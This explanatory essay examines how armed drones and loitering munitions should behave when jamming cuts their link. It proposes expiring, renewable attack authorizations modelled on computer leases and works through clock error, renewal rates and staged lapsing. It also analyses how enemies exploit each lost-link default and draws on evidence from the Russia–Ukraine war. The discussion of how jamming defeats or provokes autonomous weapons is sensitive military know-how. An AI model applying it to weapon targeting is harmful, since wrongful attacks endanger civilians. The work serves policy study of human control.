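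The time limit is probably the most dependable of the four, because a clock is much easier to build and harder to jam. But the commander has to guess before launch how long the order will stay right.

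## The case for authority that expires unless renewed

With an expiring authorization, the commander has to predict only a short time ahead. The weapon starts with permission to attack for, say, one minute, and the commander keeps renewing that permission while the attack still looks right.

Supporters think authority that expires unless renewed keeps much of what each of the other camps wants. A drone that loses its link ten seconds before it reaches an approved tank can finish its attack, because its authority hasn't expired yet. If it loses the link ten minutes away, its authority expires on the way, so it has to stop rather than arrive with ten-minute-old instructions. Supporters accept that an enemy who can jam the link for those ten minutes will save the tank.

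### Leases in computing

The design comes from file servers. A workstation often keeps its own copy of a file to avoid fetching it each time, and the server must prevent anyone from changing the file while the workstation still relies on the old copy. The server can send a message to discard the copy, but the message won't arrive if the network is down. In that case, the Andrew file system of the 1980s went ahead with the change. A workstation that was cut off could go on using outdated data until it next tried to contact the server, which might not be for ten minutes.

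In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) proposed granting a workstation that holds a copy of a file "specified rights over property for a limited period of time", typically about ten seconds. If the server can't reach the workstation, it waits for the lease to run out and then changes the file. It doesn't need a reply, because it can tell from its own clock when the workstation has stopped using the old copy.

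Authority that expires will end even if the weapon never receives an order to stop its attack. Expiry also helps commanders who hear nothing from a weapon, because once enough time has passed, they can send a patrol into the area without wondering whether the weapon is still looking for targets there.

Most file systems before 1989 used a lease of either zero length, which meant checking with the server every time, or infinite length. The argument over weapons similarly centers on two extremes. A weapon that holds fire three seconds after its last heartbeat signal behaves much like one with a three-second lease, while a weapon that continues until its fuel runs out has a lease as long as its flight. Expiring authorizations can also last for periods between these two.

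A later file system is a closer match to an armed drone. *Safe Caching in a Distributed File System for Network Attached Storage* (Burns, Rees and Long, 2000) describes an IBM project in which computers received permission over one network and wrote to shared disks over another. If only the permission network failed, an isolated computer could keep overwriting files that the server needed to give to another computer. Similarly, a drone can lose its link while its warhead still works.

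As a second safeguard, IBM's server could tell the disks to refuse the isolated computer's commands. Similarly, *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes giving AI software agents leases that the issuer withdraws on expiry, whether or not the agent cooperates. A drone that is out of contact has to enforce the expiry itself because nobody can do it from outside, so the whole design depends on a few onboard parts working properly.

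### What a grant contains

An expiring authorization is a short signed message. The table lists what it would need to contain, with invented examples.

| Part | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon | Munition 14 only | Other weapons acting on the same message |
| Area | A box of 4 by 2 kilometres | Attacks outside the area the commander considered |
| Target class | Tracked armoured vehicles | Attacks on anything else |
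| Issue time and expiry | 12:00:00 to 12:01:00 | Use of an old permission |
| Sequence number | 41 | A return to an order that the commander has replaced |
| Signature | Made with the commander's secret key | Forged or altered grants |

Each grant needs a sequence number as well as an expiry time, because an enemy could retransmit an old grant before it expires. Suppose the commander learns at 12:00:20 that refugees have entered the northern half of the box, and sends grant 42 for the southern half only. At 12:00:40, an enemy who has recorded grant 41 retransmits it while it is still valid. The weapon might then treat the northern half as authorized again, unless it checks sequence numbers and rejects any lower than the last one it accepted.

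If grant 42 never arrives, the sequence number can't help. Shrinking the area is a kind of stop order, which has no effect unless the weapon receives it, so the weapon keeps the larger area until grant 41 expires 40 seconds later.

Software that attacks computer networks to test their security needs similar limits. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) sets out the check that such a tool should make before each action. The tool may act only if the signature is genuine, the time is within the permitted window, the grant is fresh and addressed to this copy of the tool, and the target and action are both within the grant's scope.

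The paper also recommends a two-key signature, in which the client keeps the private key that signs grants and the tool holds only the public key that checks them. This matters even more for a weapon, because an enemy may recover one and take it apart. If the weapon contained the private key, the enemy could sign grants for other weapons that accept that key.

A grant can also limit the number of attacks. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) defines a lease for AI agents that expires after a set number of protected actions. Such a limit would suit a drone that carries several munitions, since a one-minute grant might otherwise allow it to use all of them.

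The weapon has to check the grant just before it fires, at the last step it can still stop. If it checks only when its software chooses a target, the software might approve an attack at second 58, while the grant is valid, and a busy processor might delay the release until second 63, after the grant has expired. Burns and colleagues had the same concern about slow computers whose commands reached the disk after their leases had ended.

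Oktenli, the researcher who suggested varying a weapon's permission by target, argues in an earlier Modern War Institute article that this check should also sit outside the AI model. An enemy who can make the model misidentify what it sees may also be able to make it misjudge what it is allowed to do. A separate component, ideally in hardware that the model doesn't control, is harder for the enemy to manipulate.

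### When the clock starts

The time limit has to run from the moment the commander issues the grant. If it ran from receipt, any delay in delivery would lengthen the permission. A one-minute grant issued at 12:00:00 and delayed by 45 seconds would end at 12:01:45, although the commander expects it to end at 12:01:00. An enemy who could hold back the message and release it later could extend the permission much further, and the commander could not be sure the weapon had stopped, however long they waited.

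If a permission's time limit runs from the moment it is issued, a delay in delivery leaves less time to use it. Gray and Cheriton calculate the time left on arrival by subtracting the delivery time, and an allowance for clock error, from the permission's full length. A one-minute permission that takes two seconds to arrive, with one second allowed for clock error, is good for 57 seconds after it arrives.

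The weapon also needs a way to relate the time of issue to its own clock. The simplest method is to set both clocks before launch and put the time of day in the grant. Burns and colleagues found a method that doesn't require the clocks to agree on the time:

1. The computer notes the time on its own clock and sends a request.
2. The server receives the request and replies.
3. If the reply arrives, the computer counts its lease from the time it noted in step 1.

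The computer counts from when it sends its request and the server from when it replies, so the computer always starts first. Its lease ends before the server's count does, provided that the two clocks run at nearly the same speed. To renew a lease this way, a weapon has to transmit, which may show the enemy where it is.

No clock runs at exactly the right speed. If the weapon's clock runs slow by at most a fraction *e*, it counts at least 1 − *e* seconds for every real second. A grant of length *L* has then ended after a real time of at most

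*L* / (1 − *e*)

If a clock loses one second in every 10,000, a one-minute grant lasts six thousandths of a second too long. A faulty clock that loses one second in ten would stretch the grant to about 67 seconds. A fast clock makes the permission lapse early, which may prevent an authorized attack but can't cause an unauthorized one.

The bound holds if the weapon's clock was right when the commander issued the grant, or if the weapon started a fresh timer, as in the request method. If the crew set the clock only before launch, its error accumulates over the whole flight. After ten hours, the clock that loses one second in 10,000 is 3.6 seconds behind, so each grant overruns by that much.

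The bound applies to the decision to attack, so the impact can come later. A missile released just before the drone's permission expires still has to fly to its target, and a loitering munition may already be in a final dive that it can no longer break off. If *F* is the longest such flight or dive, the last impact comes no later than *L* / (1 − *e*) + *F* after the commander issued the last renewal.

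A commander can work out when to stop renewing authority from the length of each grant and the longest time a weapon can fly after release. If a ceasefire starts at noon, grants last one minute and the longest flight is 20 seconds, the last renewal has to go out by about 11:58:40. With ten-minute grants, it has to go out by about 11:49:40.

An enemy who can turn back a weapon's clock can revive an expired permission. A weapon that takes its time from satellite navigation is vulnerable because false satellite signals can include a false time. *Tactical Edge Triad Architecture* (Campbell, 2026) describes a security design for military drones and sensors that may be out of contact for days. The design uses hardware counters that can only go up and a clock that detects tampering. If the clock shows a time before the mission began, perhaps because its battery failed and it reset to 1970, the device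 loses all authority. Campbell warns that equipment without such protected hardware should not rely on expiry for security-critical decisions.

### How long the permission should last

If the grant is too short, a few missing messages will end an attack for no good reason. Suppose the commander's station sends a renewal every 10 seconds, and the radio loses each one independently with probability *q*. The permission lapses after *k* misses in a row. The station sends 360 renewals an hour, and a false lapse happens whenever one arrives and the next *k* do not, so the number of false lapses per hour is about

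360 × (1 − *q*) × *q*ᵏ

The table gives the results for a good radio link that loses 10% of messages and a poor one that loses 30%.

| Misses before lapse | Time since last renewal | Distance flown at 50 m/s | False lapses per hour, 10% loss | False lapses per hour, 30% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 seconds | 1.5 km | 0.32 | 6.8 |
| 6 | 60 seconds | 3 km | 0.0003 | 0.18 |
| 12 | 120 seconds | 6 km | Practically none | 0.0001 |

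On the good link, allowing six misses instead of three cuts false lapses from about one every three hours of flight to about one every 3,000. But it also doubles how long a weapon can attack without contact, from 30 seconds to 60, and the drone can fly 3 kilometres in that time.

More frequent renewals partly avoid this trade-off. If the station sends one every two seconds and the permission still lasts 30 seconds, a false lapse happens only when 15 in a row are lost, which would practically never happen by chance on the good link. But the extra messages take up radio capacity and give the enemy more chances to locate the transmitter.

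The arithmetic holds only if the radio loses each message independently, but jamming blocks consecutive messages. Suppose a jammer transmits for 36 seconds at a time, ten times an hour. The average loss is 10%, the same as on the good link, but each burst blocks three or four renewals in a row. A weapon that allows three misses would lose its permission about ten times an hour instead of 0.32 times, while one that allows six would not lose it at all. If the jammer transmits for six minutes without a break, both weapons lose permission. A ridge between the drone and its operator can also block several renewals in a row. The average loss rate measured on a peacetime test range is therefore a poor guide to how long a grant should last in wartime.

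Radio conditions limit how short the grant can be, and the speed at which the facts behind the order change limits how long it can be. In the earlier example, holding fire became the better choice once the chance of error passed about 4%, or about 17% if the army had no second opportunity. If each minute without fresh information brings a 0.5% chance that the target has become unlawful, the chance of error reaches 4% after about eight minutes and 17% after about 36. On a busy street where the chance is 20% a minute, it reaches 4% after about ten seconds, so even a 30-second grant is too long.

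These rates are invented, and armies would find real ones hard to measure, but they suggest that a single grant length for every mission would be a mistake. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* varies the length by risk. It divides 60 minutes by a weight for each kind of permission, so an agent may hold permission to read data for 60 minutes but permission to change it for only 20. A commander might similarly use longer grants against a warship far from other traffic than against a vehicle in a town.

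The calculation also assumes that somebody looks at the target again before each renewal. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a permission can be out of date before it expires, for instance because the task is complete. It also warns that asking people to reauthorize too often leads to fatigue and blanket approvals. If each drone's authority had to be renewed every 10 seconds, an operator in charge of ten drones would have to approve 3,600 renewals an hour, too many to review carefully.

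Renewals at that pace have to be automatic, but an automatic renewal proves only that the ground station is working, not that the operator is awake or even alive. Railways faced the same problem with train drivers long ago.

Short grants of authority can be placed inside a longer one. The station renews the short grants automatically every few seconds, but only while the longer grant is in force, and a person has to confirm the longer grant every few minutes after checking the target area. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) has a suitable rule for software: no permission that one agent passes to another may last longer than the original. If the person stops confirming, the longer grant expires and the station can no longer renew the short ones. In the worst case, the weapon can attack until the longer grant ends, plus the flight time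 of anything already released. If the link is jammed, the weapon's permission still ends within a minute or so.

### Letting permissions lapse in stages

A weapon's permissions can expire in stages. The computers in the IBM project divided each lease into four phases. In the first they worked normally, and in the second they kept working while they tried to renew. If that failed, they spent the third phase finishing work they had already started, without accepting more, and the fourth saving unsaved data, so they had nothing left to do when the lease ended.

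An armed drone could wind down in a similar way, with permission to attack lapsing well before permission to track or move. For a loitering munition, the stages after the last renewal might be:

1. For 30 seconds, it may select and attack targets in the permitted class.
2. Until 60 seconds, it may finish an attack on a target that a person has approved, but may not choose a new one.
3. Until 10 minutes, it may follow and record the target without attacking.
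4. After that, it may only go home, or fly to an empty place and disarm.

The order reflects how much harm each action can do if the information behind it is wrong. It also makes a false lapse less disruptive. If the link returns after three minutes, the operator still has the target on the screen and can issue a new grant. If the munition had turned back at the first lapse, the operator might have to search for the target again.

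Campbell's design has a slower schedule, which he calls authority decay. For the first 24 hours without contact, a device keeps all the permissions it had at the start. From 24 to 48 hours it may still sense, classify and report, but may no longer recommend an attack. From 48 to 72 hours it may only sense passively and report its own status, and after that it may only preserve itself and send a location signal. Command, legal and safety officials sign the package of limits before the mission.

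Campbell lets planners change these times, and they would need to change them for drones. In one of his two examples, a group of surveillance drones flies missions of 8 to 12 hours, so the drones would land before the first reduction at 24 hours. He also forbids those drones to attack on their own at any stage. The standard schedule makes more sense for his other example, ground sensors that soldiers leave in place for 30 days.

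### Getting permission back

A weapon whose permission returns as easily as it lapses may lose and regain it many times a minute. Oktenli's article on recovery for the Modern War Institute calls this permission flapping. It can happen at the edge of radio range, or when permission depends on how well the weapon can identify its target. Suppose a weapon may attack only while its software is at least 80% confident of the identification. In drifting smoke, the readings over four seconds might be 82%, 78%, 81% and 79%, so the weapon would be allowed to fire only in the first and third seconds, even though the target had not changed.

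Engineers solve similar problems with hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for switching off and switching on. A thermostat may start the heating at 18 degrees and stop it at 20, so that it doesn't keep switching on and off around 19. Oktenli's version for weapons is "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately". The weapon in the smoke would lose permission at the first reading below 80%, and might regain it only after 20 seconds above 90%, or after a second sensor or an operator confirmed the target.

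Security is another reason for slow recovery. If one good reading restores full permission, an enemy can influence when the weapon may fire by choosing when to pause its jamming, for example when only a decoy is in view.

But slow recovery also helps an enemy who wants the weapon to hold fire. If permission returns after 20 seconds without interference, a two-second burst every 20 seconds keeps the weapon from attacking, and the jammer transmits only a tenth of the time. Oktenli notes that intermittent interference can be cheaper than continuous jamming and harder to locate. He thinks a short-range defence against a mass attack needs a different rule from a loitering munition near civilians, and he doesn't propose one waiting time for every weapon.

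Oktenli would also tie each permission to the evidence it was based on, because a renewal shows that the commander still wants the attack but not that the weapon is tracking the right target. Suppose an operator approves an attack on a lorry, which then drives behind a building. Eight seconds later, a lorry comes out on the other side. It may be a different one, so the weapon shouldn't carry the approval over just because the permission has 40 seconds left to run. The same applies if the weapon's estimated position jumps, or if its software changes between the approval and the attack.

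A renewal that arrives after the permission has lapsed needs its own rule. Suppose a commander waits for a weapon's permission to attack to run out, then sends a patrol into the area. If the link recovers and the ground station's next automatic renewal gets through, the weapon could start attacking again with the patrol in front of it. In the IBM project, once the server had begun to time out a computer, it refused to renew that computer's lease, and the computer had to wind down and recover first. The military equivalent would be for the weapon to accept only a new permission, issued by a person after checking what has changed.

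Testing would have to cover all this. According to Oktenli, Pentagon procedures already call for tests under electronic attack and in degraded conditions, but they don't include the weapon's permission state over time as a standard measurement. He wants testers to plot that state while they jam the weapon, to see whether permission ends when it should and whether it comes back too early.

### Published designs and fielded weapons

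Several designs for military systems now include some of these parts, but none has been through a realistic trial. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes turning a mission plan into signed legal clauses that a chip inside the weapon enforces. The clauses limit where, when and against which classes of target the weapon may act, and if it is out of contact, its authority lapses at those limits. An order withdrawing authority takes effect when the link returns. The paper uses a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains as its worked example and leaves lethal weapons to a later paper. Because the mission plan sets the period in advance, the design is closer to a fixed time limit than to a permission that commanders keep renewing.

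*Authority-Governed UAV Autonomy for Contested Environments* (Oktenli, 2026) describes a drone with four levels of authority that depend on how far its sensors can be trusted. Oktenli tested it in 250 runs of a browser simulation, in scenarios that included radio loss and false GPS signals, and the authority level changed within about 150 milliseconds of simulated time. The test shows that the rules work as written when the simulation supplies the sensor data, but it can't show how often a real drone in smoke or under jamming would misjudge its own sensors. A related report, *HMAA — Hierarchical Mission Authority Architecture* (2026), describes a design that calculates authority as a number between 0 and 1 from operator quality, confidence in the context, threat level and trust in the sensors. Both designs could work alongside an expiring authorization, but neither makes permission depend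 mainly on a commander's regular renewals.

No drone, missile or ground robot in service is publicly known to use an authorization to attack that expires unless commanders keep renewing it. Armed forces don't publish their lost-link software, so such a system may exist. *Quantifying the Sim-to-Real Governance Gap*, Oktenli's proposal to the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, makes the related claim that no fielded system adjusts a machine's authority in proportion to the state of its sensors.

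The nearest precedents in service are landmines. ADAM, an American artillery-delivered mine, destroys itself after 4 or 48 hours, according to the National Academies. The time is set at the factory, and nobody can extend it. The US Army's Spider system lost its ability to attack autonomously during development, according to the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, so an operator has to approve every engagement.

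The American Modular Pack Mine System comes closest to a lease. Soldiers put down a container that scatters mines on command, and the mines destroy themselves after four hours. According to the Federation of American Scientists, an operator with a remote control can restart the four hours up to three times, for a total of 16. If the operator dies or the radio fails, the mines still destroy themselves on schedule. Four hours is tolerable for a mine because it stays where it lands, but a drone flying at 50 metres a second would cover 720 kilometres in that time.

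## What each default costs when the enemy can jam

The three positions differ on whether a weapon that stops when it is cut off rewards jamming, how well weapons find the right target without a link, how lost-link programs have worked in practice, whether a commander's approval is still legally valid after contact ends, and who should be able to renew that approval. Jamming comes first because the enemy can react to whatever default an army picks.

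Jamming already stops many attacks, regardless of which default armies would prefer. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), most of today's uncrewed systems are lost when their link is cut, because they crash or drift off course. Chivers (2025) mentions a building that Russian jamming twice protected from ordinary attack drones, in *In Ukraine, a new Arsenal of Killer A.I. Drones is Being Born*. If a jammed drone crashes instead of flying home, the army loses the aircraft as well as the attack.

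### What the enemy gains from jamming each default

If drones return when they lose contact, a jammer can clear an area of them without destroying any. Suppose the munition from the earlier example comes in a version that can land, with 40 minutes of endurance and a ten-minute flight each way. Ten minutes of jamming as it arrives wastes the whole sortie, because by the time the jamming ends the munition is back at base with just enough power to fly out and return. If it regains contact on the way back and the operator turns it round, it flies into the same jamming again.

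Loitering forces the enemy to jam for longer. The same munition can circle for 20 minutes before it has to leave, and it can attack at any point in that time if the link recovers and an operator approves a target. But the enemy can jam the aircraft, wait for them to gather at their rally point and shoot them down there. Planners can move the rally point out of the enemy's reach, though the aircraft then have a longer flight back to the task.

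An armed drone that holds fire and flies on can't attack anything the jammer covers. The enemy therefore has a reason to put its jammers beside whatever it values most, such as a headquarters or a bridge. But this can reveal where those sites are, because the drone can record where the interference is strongest and bring the recording home.

If a weapon continues its mission after losing contact, the enemy loses most of the incentive to jam its link, because doing so no longer saves the target. The enemy may still spoil the weapon's aim by disrupting its satellite navigation. Jamming the link also prevents the attacker from recalling the weapon, and an enemy who doesn't mind civilian deaths may jam for that reason, since the attacker would be blamed for them.

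An expiring authorization delays the enemy's reward for jamming by the length of the grant. Suppose a jammer blocks every renewal within 5 kilometres, and munitions fly at 50 metres a second with one-minute grants. A munition that receives a renewal just before it enters the jammed area can fly another 3 kilometres before its permission lapses. The jammer therefore protects only the targets within 2 kilometres of it, about a sixth of the area it covers. A jammer with a 10-kilometre range protects a radius of 7 kilometres, about half its area, so one-minute grants weaken small jammers much more than large ones. This assumes that the munition flies straight at a target whose position it already has. A munition that has to search gets less far.

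A wargame by the US research organisation RAND offers some support for the worry about stopping. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020), in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, adapted a commercial tabletop game to include robotic combat vehicles in a company-sized battle between American and Russian forces. The rules included jamming among other countermeasures. Compared with fully autonomous and crewed vehicles, remotely operated ones had disadvantages that opponents could easily exploit, and players often used them explicitly as bait. In the 2025 journal version, Tarraf and colleagues say that the US Army did not envision vehicles that engage targets without human intervention, although the game included some. The researchers wrote the rules that made the vehicles vulnerable, so the game is better evidence of how players exploit a weakness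 than of how serious it is in the field.

The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* calls weapons that can complete missions without communications "necessary" for a US defence of the island. That is a strong argument for having some of these weapons, but it doesn't settle which targets they should attack when cut off.

Oktenli accepts that enemies will try to create protected areas by jamming, but doesn't think jammed weapons should keep full authority. The Modern War Institute article on recovery proposes that planners choose a minimum set of useful functions before the mission. A jammed weapon would then lose permission to attack but could still track a target, relay data or reposition.

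This removes part of what the enemy gains by jamming. A drone that keeps tracking a rocket launcher can report the launcher's position after leaving the jammed area, and artillery can then fire at the launcher. If the launcher drives off within minutes, or no other weapon is in range, jamming still protects the area.

### A break-even point for continuing

Nobody has published the figures that would show whether the reward for jamming outweighs the risk of wrongful attacks, so this illustration uses invented ones. A cut-off weapon that continues succeeds with probability *s*, and success is worth *V*. It attacks wrongly with probability *u*, and a wrongful attack does harm *H*. In all other cases it achieves nothing. If stopping counts as zero, continuing is better when

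*s* × *V* > *u* × *H*

The break-even value of *u* is therefore *s* × *V* / *H*, which is 1.2% when *s* = 0.6, *V* = 1 and *H* = 50. With these values, continuing is the worse choice if more than about 1 in 83 weapons attacks wrongly.

*V* shrinks if the army can try again, as in the earlier formula for holding fire. If the army can recover 80% of the benefit, *V* falls to 0.2. The table shows how far this moves the break-even point.

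| Case | *s* | *V* | *H* | Break-even *u* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munition against a vehicle in open country | 0.6 | 1 | 50 | 1.2% |
| The same, with a good second chance | 0.6 | 0.2 | 50 | 0.24% |
| Munition near civilians | 0.4 | 1 | 200 | 0.2% |
| Interceptor defending a ship | 0.6 | 20 | 50 | 24% |
| Interceptor defending a ship near an airliner route | 0.6 | 20 | 500 | 2.4% |

The interceptor can tolerate far more error because a missile that gets through may sink the ship, and there is no second chance to stop it. Most of that tolerance disappears when airliners are nearby.

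The case of the munition near civilians is worse than the table suggests, because a crowded street also raises *u*, as in the example of one tank among 100 other vehicles. An army could sensibly give the same munition different defaults over a town and over open sea.

Test results are hard to compare with these thresholds because a single accuracy figure doesn't separate wrongful attacks from failures to fire. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) describes a wargame that Stanford University's Hoover Institution ran in the fall of 2025. Players acting as Chinese military leaders could switch on an AI ship-defense system that had reached 95% accuracy in tests. If all its errors were wrongful attacks, *u* would be 5%, about four times the 1.2% in the first row but well below the 24% for a ship's interceptor.

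The players chose a setting that required a human to give the final order, but in the organisers' script the system malfunctioned anyway and killed Americans on a US vessel. Because that event was scripted, it isn't evidence of how often such systems fail. The more useful evidence is that every group kept a human in the loop however dangerous the crisis became, even though they were defending ships, where the case for continuing without contact is strongest. If jamming kept the final order from arriving, their choice would amount to holding fire.

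### When the enemy decides whether to jam

The break-even model assumes that the link is lost by accident. An enemy who can jam the link and knows the default will consider it before deciding whether to jam, which can reverse the model's conclusion about which default is better.

Suppose the weapon succeeds 80% of the time with a working link and attacks wrongly 0.2% of the time, because the operator catches most mistakes. If it continues without a link, it succeeds 60% of the time and attacks wrongly 2% of the time. With *V* = 1 and *H* = 50 as before, each mission is worth 0.7 to the army when the link works and −0.4 when the weapon continues without it. Stopping is worth 0, so it looks like the better default.

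Suppose the enemy loses as much from a successful attack as the army gains. If the weapon stops when cut off, jamming reduces the enemy's expected loss by 0.8. If the weapon continues, jamming reduces it by only 0.2, the drop from 80% to 60%. Jamming also harms the enemy, since it reveals the transmitter's position and can disturb the enemy's own radios. The table gives the army's result for two levels of that harm.

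| Cost of jamming to the enemy | Weapon stops when cut off | Weapon continues when cut off |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Enemy jams, result 0 | Enemy doesn't jam, result 0.7 |
| 0.1 | Enemy jams, result 0 | Enemy jams, result −0.4 |

When jamming is fairly expensive, continuing after losing contact is the better default because the enemy usually doesn't jam the link, so the operator can keep catching mistakes. If jamming is cheap, the enemy jams anyway, and the weapon carries out wrongful attacks that the operator could have stopped.

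Hills and broken radios also cut links, whatever the default. If they cut the link on one flight in five, the 0.7 in the table falls to 0.48, which is still well above zero. An enemy that welcomes wrongful attacks is a bigger problem. If each one is worth 10 to it as propaganda, the extra 1.8 percentage points of risk add 0.18 to what it gains by jamming. Its total gain is then 0.38, which exceeds the higher cost of 0.3, so it jams. Deterrence is then weakest near civilians, where a wrongful attack is most likely.

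The enemy also has to know about the threat to continue and believe it. Keating recalls a Cold War metaphor in which a driver playing chicken throws the steering wheel out the window so that only the other driver can swerve. In a 2019 paper, Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, imagined President Kennedy enforcing the 1962 blockade of Cuba with machines programmed to fire on any ship that tried to get through. That might have deterred Soviet leaders who doubted American resolve, but Kennedy would have had to trust the machines not to misjudge an ambiguous incident.

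Engineers' game-theoretic models of drones and jammers concern how to keep the link working. *Agent-Based Anti-Jamming Techniques for UAV Communications in Adversarial Environments* (2025) surveys these models. *Deep Q-Network Based Resilient Drone Communication* (2026) describes one in which the jammer moves first and a pair of drones responds. A lost-link default reverses that order, because the army sets the default before launch and the enemy then decides whether to jam.

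### Known and secret defaults in a crisis

A state that knows a rival's default can exploit it before the two are at war. If the rival's patrol drones go home when they lose contact, the state can clear them from a disputed strait by jamming them, without firing a shot.

Keeping the default secret creates a different danger, because the rival has to guess. It may jam the drones in the mistaken belief that they will hold fire, and so trigger an attack, or it may expect an attack and shoot down aircraft that were only going home.

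A government could announce its default, but a rival would have trouble checking it. According to Thomas Shugart's *Autonomy and International Stability* (CNAS, 2024), outsiders can see an uncrewed aircraft's position and markings, and sometimes its weapons, but can't readily tell whether a person is controlling it or what it is programmed to do in an emergency. A government can't rely on keeping its default secret either, because a rival may provoke a system to see how it reacts, perhaps by jamming it for a few minutes.

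The worst outcome is an attack that neither government ordered. It could happen like this:

1. Two navies shadow each other near a disputed island. One has armed drones overhead, with a default that planners wrote for wartime. If cut off, the drones may attack any warship that aims a fire-control radar at them.
2. The other navy jams the area to hide the movements of its ships, with no plan to attack.
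3. The drones lose contact, and after the timeout their permission state allows them to fire.
4. A ship's crew, worried about the drones, switches on its fire-control radar. A drone attacks the ship.
5. The ship's government sees an unprovoked attack. The drones' government didn't order it and can't recall the rest.

Many commanders would also expect jamming at the start of a real attack. CNAS argues that missiles give a large advantage to the navy that makes the first effective attack, and that China and the United States would each probably try to paralyse the other's command. A commander who suddenly loses contact with a whole patrol may therefore suspect that a strike has begun, and fire before checking.

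Existing agreements don't cover jamming well. Shugart (2024) writes in *Uncrewed but Confident* that a 2014 US-Chinese memorandum tells commanders not to shine lasers at the other side's personnel but gives no guidance against jamming the control channels of uncrewed vessels. He proposes that both countries agree not to interfere with those channels, announce when a system has "gone rogue", and name areas where uncrewed systems would operate unarmed. He admits that either side might drop such rules in a full crisis.

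CNAS and the Hoover Institution tested these ideas in an exercise about a future confrontation in the South China Sea. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* reports that the participants concluded the United States should publish safety rules for its uncrewed systems even if China doesn't reciprocate. Shugart said that the United States "likely isn't giving away much", because it would probably program its systems that way anyway. His argument is convincing for rules on avoiding collisions. A promise to hold fire when cut off gives away more, because it is what an enemy with a jammer would most like to know. Revealing this does little harm in peacetime, when there is no attack for jamming to stop. One compromise would be to publish a stopping default for peacetime and keep the wartime default secret, though a rival would have to trust that the systems had not already been switched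 to the wartime one.

Electronic warfare may already have pushed military drones into countries that aren't fighting. Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026) reports that the incursions took place on 12 days and that six drones fell in Estonia, one after hitting a power plant's chimney. The defence minister, Martin Herem, named errors in setting routes and Russian action as possible causes. Latvia's army said that a drone shot down by a French jet in June 2026 had entered from Russia "as a result of Russian electromagnetic warfare", according to The Jerusalem Post's *French fighter jet shoots down Russian drone in NATO airspace*. The headline calls the drone Russian, but the army hadn't said who launched it.

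In November, NATO scrambled jets after at least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace during Ukrainian strikes on Russia (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*). Later that month, Latvia sent an interceptor drone after another intruder and couldn't tell where it came from (Cole, 2026, *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*). Some of these drones may have lost their way, so the incidents are weak evidence about lost-link defaults, but they show how hard it can be for a government to work out whose drone has arrived and whether anyone meant to send it.

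Wargames point to a risk of escalation too. In the wargame behind RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), players changed the autonomy settings of their systems to signal resolve, and the systems' speed led to unintended escalation. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* objects that researchers have done little to explore arguments about AI's destabilizing role beyond the literature. The objection is fair, because a few games can show how a crisis might escalate but not how likely that is.

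### Depending less on the default

The default matters less if the enemy can rarely break the link. Many military radios use frequency hopping, which means they change frequency in an order shared only by the sender and receiver. A jammer that can't follow the changes has to spread its power, and if it covers 50 channels equally, each gets a fiftieth. Newer designs adapt to the interference. *Agent-Based Anti-Jamming Techniques for UAV Communications in Adversarial Environments* describes a scheme in which the drone repeatedly senses the interference, chooses a response and carries it out. A link that resists jamming may still accept forged messages, so messages also need digital signatures.

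Relays help by shortening the distance a signal must travel. In open air, halving the distance makes a signal about four times as strong, so a relay drone 5 kilometres from the weapon delivers about 16 times the signal of an equally powerful ground station 20 kilometres away. But the enemy can shoot down the relay, and several weapons may lose contact at once if it is lost. Some networks store messages until a path opens. This works well for a drone's pictures, but a renewal that waits too long will have expired when it arrives.

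A drone can avoid radio jamming by exchanging commands and video through a fiber-optic cable that it unspools in flight. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break. A jammed radio link may recover in a minute, but a broken cable won't, so circling and waiting is a useless default for a drone with no backup radio.

An army can also attack the jammers. A jammer has to transmit, and a weapon can home in on the transmission, much as the Harpy homes in on radar. This raises the enemy's cost of jamming. In the example above, a cost of more than 0.8 would stop the enemy from jamming even weapons that hold fire when cut off, so the army would lose almost nothing by choosing the cautious default. The enemy can respond with decoy transmitters, or with short bursts that are harder to locate. A weapon sent against a jammer will probably lose its own link as it approaches, so an army that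 wants most of its weapons to stop when cut off may still need a few that continue.

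## Jamming and terminal guidance in the Russia–Ukraine war

Russia and Ukraine jam each other's drones more heavily than any armies before them, so their war provides the most evidence of what armed forces do when drones lose contact with their operators. Both sides first tried to keep operators connected to their drones. They then began fielding drones that can finish an attack alone once an operator has picked the target. Both have also tried drones that pick targets themselves, but these are much rarer, and most of the public evidence about them comes from Ukrainian sources.

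CSIS estimates that drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides and that Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. A change in how these drones behave without a link therefore affects much of the fighting.

### From radio to cable

The typical attack drone in this war is a small quadcopter that carries an explosive and crashes into its target. The pilot wears goggles that show the view from the drone's camera, so soldiers call it a first-person-view (FPV) drone. Both armies used FPV drones widely from 2023, mostly with cheap hobby radios that had little protection against jamming.

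In *Meatgrinder* (2023), Watling and Reynolds of the London think tank RUSI put Ukraine's losses at about 10,000 drones of all kinds a month, at a time when Russian jammers covered most of the front. In 2025 they estimated that 60 to 80% of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the pilot's skill and the part of the front. Both figures include drones that were shot down, broke or ran out of battery, so neither measures losses to jamming alone. Neither army publishes that number.

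Drone makers first responded to jamming by moving their radios to frequencies that enemy jammers didn't cover. The enemy then built jammers for those frequencies, and the makers moved again. By 2024, soldiers on both sides were also putting small, short-range jammers on vehicles and in trenches.

Fiber-optic drones avoid radio jamming because their operators control them through a cable. Russian units began using them in large numbers in the Kursk region in the second half of 2024, and Ukraine followed. They now make up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about 20%, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). The share may differ in Ukraine's other forces.

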